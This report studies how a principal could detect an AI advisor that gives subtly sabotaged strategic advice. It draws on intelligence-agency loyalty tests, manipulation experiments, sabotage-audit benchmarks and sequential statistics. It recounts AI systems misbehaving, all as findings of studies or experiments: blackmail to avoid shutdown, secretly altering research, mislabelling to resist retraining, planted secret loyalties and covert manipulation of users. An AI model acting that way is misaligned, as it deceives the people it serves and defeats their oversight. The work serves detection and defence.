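# How a principal could detect an AI advisor that gives subtly sabotaged strategic advice

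## Principals, advisors and the testing of agents

Governments, companies and individuals ask AI systems for strategic advice, such as whether to sign a contract, confront a rival or accept an offer. A system serving interests other than the user's could give advice that looks competent but is slightly worse than its best. Intelligence services have long had a similar problem with their agents, the people who secretly supply them with information, because a service cannot directly observe whether an agent is loyal. The services developed tests of loyalty, and researchers now try comparable tests on AI systems.

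Suppose an energy minister must decide whether to sign a ten-year gas contract now or hold out until spring. An AI system reads the ministry's files and writes a memo that recommends signing. Its figures are correct, it sets out the risks, and the minister's staff find the argument convincing. But the files also contain signs that the supplier is short of cash and would probably accept a lower price in a few months. The memo mentions this only in half a sentence in an annex. The minister signs, the contract turns out tolerable, and nobody learns what price the supplier would have accepted in spring.

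The minister is the *principal*, the person or institution that receives the advice and bears the consequences. The AI system is the *advisor*. *Sabotaged advice* is advice that looks competent but that the advisor has deliberately made worse for the principal than it could have been. Principals run this risk because they cannot do the work themselves, and a principal who could check every step would have had little reason to delegate. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, described intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making.

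### Sabotage, error, flattery and refusal

The gas memo alone doesn't prove sabotage, because an advisor that had misjudged the supplier's finances would have written the same memo. Changing the interests at stake would change a sabotaged answer but not an honest error, which comes from a hard question or a gap in the evidence.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. The right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied a sentence about what the developer would do with the label. When the right label would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong one in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the stated consequence was reversed, the figure fell to 3.3%, so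 the model could evidently read the transcripts. Models from four other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls, but the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and they warn against ranking companies by these numbers.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, favors whatever the principal already thinks. A flattering advisor would have recommended signing or waiting depending on which the minister wanted. Open refusal does less harm than flattery or sabotage because the principal knows that the advice is missing and can ask elsewhere. *Sandbagging*, deliberately performing below one's ability, is a wider term that covers both a model that hides a skill in a test and an advisor that holds back its best analysis.

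### How an advisor could become disloyal

Training can produce an objective that nobody intended, because developers reward outputs, and whatever internal tendency yields those outputs survives. A model can also pick up tendencies from the text it learns from. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account, and Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled its shutdown. Graves (2026) recounts Anthropic's latest explanation in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, which is that the training text included decades of fiction about machines resisting shutdown, and the model followed the pattern of those stories.

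A developer, or an employee acting alone, can deliberately plant a loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective that favours a specific actor and becomes active under a private condition. An advisor with such a loyalty might give excellent advice for years and skew it only when the planter's interests were involved. Cruder favouritism requires only an instruction. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by the head of engineering at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that someone had changed the standing instructions of its model Grok so that it would refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

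An outsider can tamper with a model through its training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1, creating a weakness that let users get past the model's safety rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *AI Integrity*, stresses that one person did this alone and that a state could do far more. But the tampering only loosened R1's restrictions, and it is harder to make a model serve a particular party's interests.

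### Evidence from deployed systems and simulations

There is no publicly confirmed case of a deployed advisor deliberately giving a principal worse strategic advice. Finke and Casper came closest to finding one. They fixed their analysis in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompt templates and scored how favourable each answer was. Some templates asked for advice, such as how the user should change their dealings with the company.

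Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own maker's controversies compared with those of others, and the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was below one in 100,000. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 means wholly favourable to the maker and wholly unfavourable to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. Ordinary use would not have revealed a lean of that size, which was detected only through statistics over many answers. The study shows biased advice in the field, but Finke and Casper leave open whether the developers intended the lean, caused it by accident, or did neither and it emerged by itself as an objective.

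Some models have gone further in simulations. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each on a fictional research project that the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of its runs while presenting it as normal. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one hidden change. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes overrode the team openly. The researchers had searched for situations likely to provoke this behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

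Developers publish their own assessments. Anthropic (2025) listed "decision sabotage within major governments" among the routes to catastrophe that it examined. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. But the company has raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

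In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought the claim about covert capabilities was probably true for now, but pointed out that it rests on evaluations, and that a model with such capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Outside scrutiny has been light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

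On planted loyalties, IAPS judged that the models it considered lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker across many situations, but expected that this might soon change. The absence of known cases offers limited reassurance, because well-made sabotage would rarely be discovered.

### Why strategic advice is hard to check

A principal can test an AI system's code by running it, but has no such direct test for strategic advice. A minister makes only a few large decisions a year, and the results of a ten-year contract may arrive after the minister has left office. Luck affects those results far more than a small difference in the quality of advice does. If sabotage lowered the chance of success from 60% to 55%, the principal would lose, on average, half a success in every ten decisions, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. The principal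 also never sees what would have happened under a different decision. If the ministry had waited to sign the contract, the supplier might have cut its price, or a cold winter might have pushed the price up.

Good prose makes the problem worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Graves looks at an earlier stage. Before an analyst opens a clean, plausible morning brief, the system has chosen which reports to include and framed the uncertainty in one direction. She compares the system to Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union and rose to head his service's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section. Besides stealing secrets, Philby was in a position to influence how his service understood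 the Soviet Union.

### The CIA's plan and the case for counterintelligence

Intelligence agencies are already preparing to use AI advisors. On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced a plan to put AI "co-workers" into the agency's analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the tools would help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He expected the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports a two-year schedule for the co-workers.

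The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, defended the pace. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, reports Ratcliffe as saying that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. Ellis's assurance about thinking is hard to reconcile with the plan, because a system that drafts key judgments is giving advice, no matter who signs the final version.

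AI models also run on classified US military networks, and the Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil has passed 1.3 million users, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk by two elements, authorised access and actions that damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. They argue that models now meet both conditions, but that most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover them. They want agencies to test models under the conditions of actual use, monitor them continuously, and add controls that work even when testing and monitoring fail. They concede that misbehaviour in artificial tests does not establish that deployed models will behave the same way.

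Graves defines the problem more narrowly. She treats it as counterintelligence when a system has trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what the institution sees, while its own process remains hard to inspect. She classes invented facts as an accuracy problem and break-ins by attackers as a security problem. In a counterintelligence case, the institution must ask whether the system is doing the job it is supposed to do. Graves would give that question to an officer inside the agency, who would re-examine deployed models periodically, as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff, and help assess the damage when one proved unreliable. She argues by analogy and offers no measurements, so she does not show that any test can answer the question.

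### How services tested their agents

In intelligence work, an *agent* is a person who secretly supplies information to a service. This report uses the word only in that sense, never for software. A *case officer* recruits, directs and judges the agent. The officer's central concern is the agent's *bona fides*, the evidence that he is who he says he is and works for whom he says he does. A *double agent* pretends to serve one service while working under the control of its opponent. To build trust in the double agent, the opponent lets him pass *chicken feed*, which is true but unimportant information. Britain's Double-Cross System did this with German agents in the Second World War.

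Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA article written some twenty years after the United States entered that war and later declassified, calls testing "a continuous process". Most of these methods come from that article:

- Officers questioned the agent, often in a friendly way, and compared his professed motives with what his story and conduct suggested.
- They gave him a polygraph test early and repeated it later.
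- They searched records for his past, and for people with family, emotional or business ties to him.
- They followed up the leads he supplied to see whether anything was there.
- Technicians examined his documents and equipment.
- Surveillance teams watched him, and the service tapped his mail and telephone where it safely could.
- Analysts studied the substance of his reporting.
- Where possible, the service got an independent view of him from another operation.
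- It could pass chosen information to the opponent through him and use other operations to watch for a reaction.
- In a *known-answer test*, the service set a question or task whose correct result it already knew and which the agent believed to be real.

Several of these methods depend on a *controlled channel*, a line of communication whose contents the tester fully records and can vary. Begoum thought it essential to control communications at least partly, and warned that even a fully controlled agent might secretly signal his own side. An experienced double agent could also know more about espionage than the officer who ran him. A principal has the same problem when the advisor knows more than the principal about the subject, and perhaps about the published tests.

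### A human agent and a model

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That may be true of the damage, but the methods of detection differ. A principal can copy a model, restart it from the same state, change one detail of a question and compare the answers, whereas a case officer deals with one person who remembers every test. Researchers can also use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, for example to flag deceptive answers. They can combine such tools with interviews and experiments in an *alignment audit*, an investigation meant to find hidden objectives or loyalties. A principal's options depend on who holds the model. A ministry that buys answers from a vendor can repeat its questions but usually cannot examine the model's internals.

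Repeating a test many times produces more *false alarms*, which are results that mark a loyal advisor as a saboteur. A test that errs once in a hundred times will raise about a hundred false alarms in ten thousand runs on a loyal model. Agreement between copies of a model is also weaker evidence than agreement between two agents whom a service recruited separately, because those agents have separate histories. Finke and Casper point out that an AI system's biases recur identically across hundreds of millions of instances. Ten copies that endorse the gas contract are under *common control*, which means that they seem independent but are controlled by the same party or share the same fault. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a capacity called *evaluation awareness*, and behave well until the test ends.

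Human traitors have often come to light through evidence from outside routine checks. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, escaped the bureau's monitoring for more than two decades. Graves recounts that the bureau caught him only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means, and investigators reached him through his finances, reports from sources and an interagency inquiry. If someone planted a disloyal objective in an AI advisor, that person may still confess, defect or leave a trail of payments. If the objective arose by accident in training, there is no such person, so the evidence has to come from the model, its training and its advice.

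## What sabotaged advice looks like and who notices it

Advice can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Every principal can at least read the advice, and staff can check each statement against the files, but these checks can miss sabotage that contains no false statements.

### How true statements can mislead

An advisor that summarises thousands of pages has to leave almost everything out. The memo on the ten-year gas contract mentioned the supplier's shortage of cash only in half a sentence in an annex. Someone who checks the memo line by line will find no error, because the fault is how little it says about the shortage. To notice that, the reader has to know the files or work out in advance what a good memo on the subject would contain.

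The advisor also steers a decision by choosing which options to present. Suppose the memo offers the minister a ten-year contract, a delay until spring, or purchases on the daily market. With no two-year contract on the list, the ten-year contract looks like the safe middle course. The advisor also picks the criterion for ranking the options. Certainty of price favours the ten-year contract, expected cost might favour waiting, and a competent advisor could defend either ranking.

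Words that express uncertainty give an advisor even more freedom to slant a memo. If the chance of a price cut is 40%, both "there is a real chance of a lower price" and "the price will probably not fall" are true. An advisor could use the first kind of phrasing for the dangers of waiting and the second for its benefits. The minister would then lean toward signing, although the memo misstated no probability. Asking for numbers removes some of this freedom, but the advisor still supplies the numbers.

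A warning also loses value as a decision becomes harder to reverse. News of the supplier's money troubles is most useful before negotiations start and almost useless after the contract is signed. An advisor that warns late can still point to the memo containing the warning.

Honest advisors do all of these things too. They omit facts that turn out to matter, choose debatable yardsticks, hedge unevenly and run late.

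Wartime planners relied on that resemblance. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's predecessor, issued its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for ordinary people in enemy-held territory. Much of the manual deals with physical damage, but one part recommends disrupting offices and meetings by insisting on official channels, referring decisions to large committees and haggling over exact wording. The manual also advises choosing acts for which many people could be responsible. No reliable figures show how much harm its readers did, and successful sabotage of this kind would have been recorded as ordinary incompetence. Office workers today often recognise their own meetings in the manual, which supports its point about disguise but doesn't show that the methods hurt the enemy.

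### The case of Ana Montes

Ana Montes gave advice at a much higher level. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she worked at the Justice Department and objected strongly to US policy in Nicaragua. She spied for Cuba throughout her time as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, from 1985 until 2001. The fullest public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005).

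At the DIA she wrote research papers on El Salvador and Guatemala, switched to covering Nicaragua in about 1990, and took over analysis of Cuba in February 1993. She became the Defense Department's leading analyst on Cuba and briefed senior American and foreign officials. When Cuba shot down planes belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue in 1996, she served as an expert analyst in the military's joint intelligence center.

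Her supervisor said that policymakers and other agencies praised her early papers for their timeliness and clarity. She received repeated top ratings, a civilian service award in 1990 and a place in a program for exceptional analysts. George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, gave her a certificate of distinction.

After her arrest, Montes told interviewers that she had tried hard to say and write only what she could support with available intelligence. A conscientious analyst would follow the same rule, and reviewers who checked her sources would have found support for her claims. But the rule still let her choose which supported statements to include. Her account is self-serving, since she may have wanted investigators to think her analysis was sound.

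Investigators learned far more about what Montes leaked than about whether she slanted her analysis. The government's damage assessment concentrated on the classified information she put at risk, and she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage. The Washington Times (2003) described her as able to influence US policy, but that does not prove she did. The best-known dispute concerns a 1998 Pentagon report which concluded that Cuba posed no significant military threat. In 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, called the report unbalanced and pointed out that Montes had helped draft it. But a loyal analyst could have reached the same conclusion, because Cuba had lost much of its Soviet and Russian support after 1991. To determine whether she slanted the report, investigators would have needed to know what a loyal analyst would have written from the same files.

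Several people did have doubts, but their doubts concerned Montes herself and not her papers:

- When she left the Justice Department, an official there suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. She answered investigators in 1986 that a citizen had the right to disagree with the government.
- In 1991 she admitted that she had given false information when she applied to the DIA. Security staff thought that she tended to "twist the truth" to suit herself, but they renewed her access.
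- A supervisor knew that her politics leaned left and never questioned her loyalty.
- In 1996 one DIA employee reported a concern about her, and a security review found too little to justify an investigation. The Washington Times puts the first suspicion in 1994.

To avoid detection, Montes also memorised secrets instead of carrying documents out of the building, and she searched the computer systems only for subjects her job could explain. She spied out of conviction and said she would have refused payment, so investigators had no trail of unexplained wealth like the one that helped expose Aldrich Ames.

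A DIA investigator identified Montes by matching her records to clues about an unidentified Cuban agent the FBI had been looking for in Washington, not by noticing anything in her writing. FBI agents arrested her on 21 September 2001. A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". Stars and Stripes (2022) recounts that the chief of the Cuba unit at FBI headquarters described the inquiry to a trusted colleague, Robert Hanssen, who was secretly working for Russia.

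### What ordinary users notice

Nobody knows how much of Montes's advice was slanted, so her case cannot show how often readers miss slanted advice. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which advisors have a hidden aim.

In one randomised experiment, 233 people played users who needed help with a decision. Of these, 116 faced financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and 117 faced emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each participant worked through three scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked with an advisor for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

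All the advisors ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and received a summary of the participant's personality. The neutral advisor had instructions to serve the user. A second advisor had the covert aim of promoting one of the harmful options. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. In the table below, a harmful shift is a move in the participant's preference toward a harmful option. The shifts are shares of all decisions, and the other columns are shares of participants.

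| Decisions | Advisor | Harmful shifts | Found it helpful | Noticed signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| Financial | Covert aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Covert aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional | Covert aim | 42.3% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Covert aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

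Of the 154 people who dealt with a manipulative advisor, 126 found it helpful and only 23 reported signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive. More may have been suspicious, because these figures come from open comments. Giving the advisor a list of tactics did not clearly make it more effective, so a hidden aim alone was enough to do the damage. More than a quarter of financial decisions also got worse after honest advice from the neutral advisor, so a principal can't infer sabotage from a bad decision.

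These participants made hypothetical choices, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to keep. They used either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Search users picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, even though those books appeared near the top of the results. When a chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the share was 26.8%, not significantly higher. When the chatbot was told to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. Position alone therefore had little effect in this setting, and most of the increase came from what the chatbot said about the books.

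Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. Those who did could usually tell where it was, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. A warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the share of sponsored choices only to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide their intent. Reports of bias fell to 14.6% and sponsored choices to 40.7%. Hiding it thus cut the chatbots' success rate by about a third, though they still did much better than the search engine. An advisor that must hide sabotage from a careful reader may lose a similar share of its effect, in which case scrutiny would limit the damage even if the sabotage went undetected.

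Looking for pushy language is a poor way to find manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. They told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained such cues, against 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. A reviewer who counted such cues would have rated the second version much safer, although it was about as persuasive.

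### What reviewers catch

The participants in these experiments were not looking for sabotage. Reviewers who know it may be present should do better, and a principal could use another AI model as the reviewer. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested whether AI models could identify manipulative AI assistants by reading their conversations with simulated users. The assistants advised on eight kinds of decision, and some had instructions to lead the user to a poor choice. The reviewing models almost never accused a benign assistant, but they missed 73% of the manipulative ones on average.

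The researchers then asked the reviewing models for a score from 0 to 10 and found that a threshold of 2 worked best, cutting the misses to 20%. The models had evidently detected signs of manipulation that were too weak for a "yes". A low threshold can also cause more false alarms. The experiment was a small hackathon project with now-old models, so the exact rates will not apply elsewhere.

A 2026 benchmark built on nine machine-learning research projects was a tougher test of reviewers. For each project, the researchers wrote an honest version of the code that reproduced a published finding, and one or two sabotaged versions that changed the finding. An auditor received the paper and one version of the code, with a 50% chance of sabotage. The auditor then estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed up to five fixes, in order of likelihood.

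The researchers scored these probabilities with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take one sabotaged project and one honest project at random. AUROC is the probability that the auditor gave the sabotaged one the higher score, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(sabotaged score > honest score) + ½ P(equal scores)

Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.77 when it could run experiments on the code. It would therefore rate the honest project as more suspicious in about 23 of every 100 pairs of one honest and one sabotaged project. Its first proposed fix was right for 42% of the sabotaged projects, and at least one of its five proposed fixes was right for 53%. Human auditors, who had two hours for each project, AI assistance and a finished audit by OpenAI's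 GPT-5.2, reached 0.68. Their corresponding figures for the fixes were 38% and 54%.

Auditors were better at finding formal errors in code or mathematics than at judging questionable choices, such as which data to use. Gemini's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one when the fault was a formal error. This difference is discouraging for a principal, because a strategic memo consists mostly of choices.

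Much of the trouble came from bugs and strange decisions that occur in real research code without anyone intending sabotage. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors tended to treat these as suspicious, and most of the probabilities they gave for sabotage were above 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept them as reasonable and usually stayed below 50%, even when its own list of fixes included the correct one. The auditors often found the suspicious detail easily but had trouble deciding whether someone had put it there on purpose. The minister's staff would have the same difficulty with the half sentence in the annex.

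AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor who is equally suspicious of every project is not penalized for it. But pooling scores from auditors who differ in how suspicious they are can lower the AUROC. Suppose one reviewer gives a sabotaged project 90% and an honest one 70%, while a less suspicious colleague gives 50% and 20%. Each reviewer ranks the sabotaged project higher. In the pooled scores, however, the first reviewer's honest project ranks above the second reviewer's sabotaged one, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The human auditors in the benchmark disagreed about how suspicious to be, which lowered their result. An institution that collects ratings from several reviewers should therefore compare each reviewer's scores with that reviewer's usual level.

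### Careful reading of strategic advice

Careful readers can find false statements, wrong sums and sources that do not support a claim. They can also notice an omission if they know the subject well enough. Staff could improve their chances by listing the questions a memo must answer before they open it, so that the advisor does not decide for them which questions matter. These checks do not reveal why a fact is missing. The rates from the experiments may also be too high or too low for their situation.

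A ministry should be better able to notice sabotaged advice than a shopper who spends a few minutes choosing a book and has little to lose, because it has specialists, weeks of preparation and rival departments that want to find mistakes. But competence may protect less than one would expect. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reported on an experiment with investment decisions in which biased AI recommendations could lead people away from the best option, even those who would have decided very well on their own.

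Professionals also challenge advice, though the reply may not help them. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who worked with AI-generated analyses. When the consultants objected, the models argued harder for the analyses, with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Nobody had told those models to sabotage anything, so a minister's staff could not treat such a defence as a sign of disloyalty, but they might still give in to it.

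Results also vary by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In their health experiment, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the information cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. A rate measured for British investors is therefore weak evidence about a defence ministry in Asia.

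The code auditors knew that half the projects contained sabotage, they could run the code, and a correct finding existed for comparison. A minister's staff have none of these advantages. But the auditors had only two hours with unfamiliar code, while staff may have known their subject for decades. Newer AI reviewers may also do better than the models in the benchmark.

Montes's readers were more like a ministry's staff than any of these groups were. They were specialists who read her work for up to sixteen years and gave her awards, but nobody knows how much of that work, if any, she slanted.

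## What a record of outcomes can and cannot show

A principal who cannot find sabotage by reading the advice could judge the advisor by its results. The simplest way is to follow the advice, count the successes and look for a shortfall. This takes no expertise in the subject and no access to the model, and the advisor cannot improve a bad record by writing persuasively. Case officers did something similar when they followed up an agent's leads. But small differences in quality show up only over a great many decisions.

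### How many decisions it takes

Suppose again that sabotage lowers the success rate of an advisor's recommendations from 60% to 55%. The principal chooses a false-alarm rate, α, and the test's power, 1 − β, which is the probability that it catches a saboteur. Common choices are 5% and 80%. The US standards agency NIST gives this formula for the number of cases needed:

N ≥ [ (z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ ]²

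Here p₀ is the honest success rate, p₁ is the rate under sabotage and δ is the difference between them. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for 80% power. With these numbers:

N ≥ [ (1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.497) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 600

Over 600 decisions, an honest advisor would average 360 successes and the saboteur 330. The principal would raise the alarm at 340 or fewer. At one major decision a month, the test would take 50 years, and the saboteur would still have a one in five chance of passing.

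Cruder sabotage is easier to catch. If it lowered the success rate to 50%, about 150 decisions would be enough to detect it, though collecting them would still take more than twelve years. The formula divides by the square of the difference in success rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

A principal who fixes the number of decisions in advance has to keep counting even when the early results are lopsided. The US Navy had this problem during the Second World War when it compared pairs of projectile designs by firing both, because the standard method fixed the number of firings, such as 1,000, before the trial began. The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to stop such trials early.

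Wald's sequential test updates after every case. The principal keeps a running ratio of how probable the record so far would be under sabotage to how probable it would be under honest advice. The ratio starts at 1. In the example, each success multiplies it by 0.55/0.60, or about 0.917, and each failure multiplies it by 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. The principal then follows three rules:

- If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16, stop and conclude that the advisor is sabotaging.
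- If it falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, stop and conclude that the advisor is honest.
- Otherwise, wait for the next decision.

A single result counts for very little. Starting from 1, the ratio would need 24 failures in a row to reach 16.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so we can estimate how long the test lasts. Under sabotage, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.55 × ln(0.917) + 0.45 × ln(1.125) ≈ 0.00515 per decision. The test ends at ln(16) ≈ 2.77 in 80% of cases and at ln(0.21) ≈ −1.56 in the other 20%, so the average total rise is about 1.906. Dividing this by 0.00515 gives an average length of about 370 decisions. The same calculation for a loyal advisor gives about 263. Both figures are slightly too low, because the last result usually moves the ratio a little past the limit. An unlucky principal could wait longer than 600 decisions.

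| Success rate, honest and sabotaged | Fixed number of decisions | Sequential average, saboteur | Sequential average, loyal advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 151 | 93 | 67 |
| 60% and 55% | 600 | 370 | 263 |
| 60% and 58% | 3,730 | 2,300 | 1,630 |

At one decision a month, 370 decisions take about 31 years. A better statistical test would not shorten that time much, because Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A principal who wants a faster answer has to collect more informative data than successes and failures.

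### Why real decisions are harder

These calculations assume that the principal knows how often honest advice would succeed. Suppose the ministry assumes 60%, but its problems are harder than it thinks and the true rate is 57%. The 600-decision test would then wrongly flag an honest advisor about 45% of the time instead of 5%. If the true rate were 63% and sabotage lowered it to 58%, the test would detect the sabotage only about 27% of the time. The ministry could estimate the true rate by giving similar decisions to an advisor it trusts, but the test would then need about 1,200 decisions from each advisor.

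Outcomes can also share a cause, as when one mild winter makes a whole year of energy purchases look foolish. If the outcomes of each year's twelve decisions had a correlation of only 0.1, the ministry would need 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many decisions as if they were independent, or about 1,260.

Some decisions are much harder than others, and medicine has a method of adjusting for differences in difficulty. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) adapted Wald's test to patients with different risks of dying. The paper applied the adapted test to old records, including those of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. The test could have raised an alarm about Shipman well before he was exposed.

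The adjustment gives more weight to surprising failures. Suppose sabotage halves the odds of success. If honest advice would succeed 90% of the time, sabotaged advice would succeed about 82% of the time, and a failure multiplies Wald's ratio by 1.8. If honest advice would succeed only 30% of the time, a failure multiplies the ratio by 1.2.

Hospitals can estimate these risks from many similar patients. One later study of the method covered 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. A ministry would have to guess the odds of success for each decision. If it asked the advisor for them, a saboteur could give low odds for the decisions it meant to spoil.

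Rare sabotage is even harder to find. Suppose the advisor spoils one decision in twenty, cutting its chance of success from 60% to 20%. The overall rate falls only to 58%, and the fixed test would take about 3,730 decisions, or more than 300 years. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives a rule of thumb for factories: 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That rule depends on faulty parts failing their tests and on the tested parts resembling the rest. But sabotaged advice can still turn out well by luck, and a saboteur could choose to spoil only the largest decisions. Hundreds of honest answers about office leases would then be weak evidence that advice on a gas contract is honest, and the saboteur might even give honest answers on such minor matters to win trust.

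The principal could count money instead of successes, so that large decisions weigh more, but the total then depends heavily on luck in a few cases. If one of ten decisions accounts for half the money and the other nine share the rest equally, the weighted record is only about as informative as 3.6 equally weighted decisions.

### What a single recommendation reveals

Perhaps the principal could judge each recommendation on its merits, without waiting for the results. Chess gives a rough idea of how much the principal could learn from one recommendation. Ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to about 3,500 for the best chess programs. When two players are 300 points apart, a few games are enough to show reasonably well which is stronger, because the stronger one should score about 85%.

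One recommended move barely distinguishes a strong engine from a weaker one. Suppose a game consists of 30 independent moves that matter equally. Over the whole game, the stronger player's advantage grows by a factor of 30, while luck partly cancels and grows only by the square root of 30, about 5.5. A 300-point gap over a full game therefore shrinks to about 55 points for a single move, and the stronger engine would come out ahead about 58% of the time. Even the gap between a weak player and the best engine, about nine steps of 300 points, shrinks to fewer than two steps.

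Real games are less even than this. On most moves, two good engines would do equally well, and the result depends on a few positions in which one of them blunders. In such a position, one move can reveal almost as much as a whole game. Strategic advice is probably similar, since a few decisions usually matter far more than the rest. But the principal has to recognise those decisions. A chess player can find a blunder afterwards by consulting a stronger engine, but a minister has no such engine for gas contracts. A principal who compares two advisors might even prefer the weaker one, because its recommendations are closer to the principal's own judgment.

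### How much error a saboteur could hide in

A shortfall would not prove sabotage even if the principal could measure it precisely, because honest models also make many mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. The first round had 11 tasks in five areas, including research design and short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same context as a new employee and had one attempt, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff.

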